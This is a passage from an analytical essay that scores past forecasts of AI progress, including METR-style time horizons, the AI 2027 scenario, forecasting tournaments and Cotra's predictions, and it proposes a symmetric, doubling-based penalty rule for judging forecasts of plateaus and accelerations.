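Ho and colleagues fitted an unadjusted trend line to the best models released before September 2024 and compared its forecast with the following year's results. They chose that date to make the test hard, because reasoning models were about to appear. Every record-setting model after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and the line's forecast was slightly too low.

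A small error on their ability scale can become a large one when converted to hours. When they fitted a line with one bend to the full record, the bend came in April 2024, and the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecaster who kept using the old slope for a year after the bend would end up 0.34 units too low, which is a 3.5-fold underestimate of the time horizon under their conversion. Their September line probably had a smaller error, because it already included a few months of faster growth.

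Ho and colleagues also built a method for detecting such accelerations. In simulations, it detected within two to three months that the slope had doubled, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations that had no acceleration. In the real data, the estimated increase was 1.95-fold, just below the twofold threshold for an alarm, so a forecaster who adjusted only after an alarm would have missed this break.

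### Forecasts of rapid acceleration

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assumed that the time horizon would grow faster than exponentially. That August, tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's results in *tdko's Shortform*, and commenters compared them with the scenario. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by the end of that month, but the best actual score was about 75%. The scenario's 80% time horizon reached four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. At the end of the year, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of under five hours, which implies an 80% horizon of under an hour if the ratio between the two was similar to GPT-5's.

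Another forecaster had thought that much larger reinforcement learning and training runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that developers scaled up both, but no large jump followed. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. The doubling time in 2025 was about 135 days, compared with 210 historically. Extending the historical slope from January would have given about an hour and a half, which is 0.6 doublings too low. The eight-hour scenario was 1.8 doublings too high, although Opus 4.6 passed eight hours only six months later.

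By early 2026, the *AI 2027* forecasters were correcting in the other direction, toward faster progress. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of them shortened the horizon's estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and another shortened it to 4.5. Their old estimate had been slower than METR's trend, which doubled every 4.3 months.

The same scenario can also be too fast on one measure and too slow on another. Naam calculates that the 80% horizons in *AI 2027* are 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work. Horizons derived from ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's, so the scenario's horizons are about three times as long as the benchmark trend implies, which puts it some seven months ahead. But according to Mowshowitz, the twofold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic came several months earlier than in the scenario.

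Time horizon forecasts can differ just as much because they cover different tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only for programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, so it doesn't contradict Cotra's forecast of 24 hours.

### Panels of forecasters and experts

In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks. The median forecast for the best score by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 12.7%. The actual best score was 50.3%. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the forecast was 57.1% and the actual best score was 67.5%.

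The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) and 80 experts on AI and other risks. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in the field expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across this question and three benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

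These panels gave only final numbers, so we can't tell from their errors whether the forecasters started from too flat a trend or adjusted a good one badly. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but four questions about the same few years of progress are not enough evidence that experts generally forecast better.

Cotra's forecasts for 2025, by contrast, were too high. Answering a survey by the forecasting organisation Sage in December 2024, Cotra overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which the best score rose from about 2% to 24% a week after Cotra answered. Cotra underestimated the revenue of three leading AI companies, predicting $17 billion a year when it reached $30.5 billion. Part of that error may come from Sage's baseline of $4.5 billion for 2024. The true figure may have been $6.4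 billion, in which case revenue grew 4.8-fold instead of almost sevenfold.

Most expert surveys ask about dates that are still far off, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration. The way forecasts are revised offers weaker evidence. If forecasters already use everything they know, new information should move their dates later as often as earlier. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. Forecasts from prediction markets and compute-based models have also moved earlier. This suggests that forecasters had been too slow to update, but all of these forecasts were revised in response to the same new AI models, so they are not independent evidence.

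### Forecasts with and without an event

A conditional forecast contains two predictions, one for if an event happens and one for if it doesn't. Policymakers need both because the difference between them is the predicted effect of their decision. But only one case will occur, so nobody can score the prediction for the other. For example, if Moonshot keeps some of its overseas chips, nobody will find out whether losing them all would have doubled the time between its releases.

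Suppose two forecasters both give a compute slowdown a 40% chance and expect the time horizon to grow 48-fold in two years if there is no slowdown. If there is one, the first expects 18-fold growth and the second 40-fold. No slowdown occurs, and the horizon grows 45-fold. Their forecasts for growth without a slowdown were equally accurate. But if they had published only their probability-weighted averages, 36-fold and 45-fold, the second forecaster would seem more accurate, even though their estimates of growth under a slowdown were never tested.

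A scorer can still partly check such a forecast by judging the prediction for the case that occurred and, separately, the probability given to the event. The predictions for the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, must also match the forecaster's overall forecast, which anyone can check before the outcome is known. For example, someone who gives the first forecaster's numbers but expects 45-fold growth overall has made a mistake. Forecasters can also predict earlier steps in the causal chain, such as how soon a chip rule will reduce orders, and these predictions can be scored sooner.

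When forecasts cover many similar possible events, some of the events happen and others don't, so scorers can check both yes and no forecasts. There have been too few AI export controls and new training methods to check forecasts about them this way.

Even accurate answers to both questions may not isolate the event effect. If investors cut funding because new models disappoint them, whatever made the models disappointing would also explain part of the slower capability growth in the slowdown case. Randomly assigning compute to research teams, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, would remove this problem, but only for effects within a single laboratory.

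### Whether the errors run in one direction

The next table collects the numerical forecasts that someone can already score, at least provisionally.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, 2021: MATH score in mid-2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| Superforecasters, 2022: Olympiad gold | 2035 | 2025 | Too late |
| Cotra, December 2024: AI revenue in 2025 | $17 billion | $30.5 billion | Too low |
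| *AI 2027*, April 2025: SWE-bench that August | 85% | 75% | Too high |
| Cotra, January 2026: time horizon | 24 hours | About 40 hours so far | Too low |
| Cotra, January 2026: ECI | 169 | At least 166 so far | Small |

Forecasts have more often been too low than too high, but the direction of the error has changed over time. A forecaster who responded to the underestimates of the 2021 and 2022 panels by raising every benchmark forecast would have made the errors of 2025 worse, because those were overestimates. The two forecasts of a limit described in earlier sections, the 2022 date for data exhaustion and the single S-curve, both underestimated progress.

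These forecasts are also far from independent. If *n* errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth

independent cases = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Six forecasts with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent cases. The correlation is a guess, but it could easily be that high, since one new training method can raise benchmark scores, the time horizon and revenue together.

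The record gives little reason to think that adjusted forecasts beat the plain trend. *AI 2027* and the eight-hour scenario were less accurate than the trend they departed from. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was more accurate than the long-run trend but, so far, less accurate than the recent one. How many years were used to fit the trend mattered more than any adjustment for a particular event. The right period is also easier to choose in hindsight, and in September 2024 a steep trend fitted to a short period would have rested on hardly any data.

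### One rule for plateaus and accelerations

People who expect a plateau and people who expect rapid acceleration should face the same test. One fair method measures errors in doublings, so that predicting half the outcome costs as much as predicting twice the outcome. For a forecast of the *q*th percentile, where *q* is a fraction such as 0.2, the standard penalty is

*q* × error if the outcome is higher than the forecast

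(1 − *q*) × error if it is lower

The table sums the penalties for the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles. A forecast without a range has the same number at all three percentiles, so its penalty is one and a half times its error. The last column shows how much the ranking depends on the final measurement.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Hours | Penalty if the outcome is 40 hours | Penalty if it is 100 hours |
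|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of the single S-curve | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Long-run line | 16.4 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Cotra, January | 15, 24 and 40 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Line since 2024 | 43 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Cotra, March | 100 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Twice the growth rate since 2024 | 364 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

At 40 hours, the S-curve and the doubled growth rate score about equally badly. If the scorer measured errors in hours instead, the S-curve would be off by 35 and the doubled rate by 324, so predicting a plateau would look much safer.

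A forecast has to be worded as strictly as it is scored. In January, Cotra predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would probably still be unable to write a paper publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. By summer, Cotra thought this prediction had failed, but Planned Obsolescence (2026) describes the case as more ambiguous than it first seemed. Predictions that growth will slow "soon" are even harder to score, because forecasters can keep moving the date. A forecaster who expects a plateau should therefore publish a number for each of the next few years, as anyone extending an exponential does automatically.
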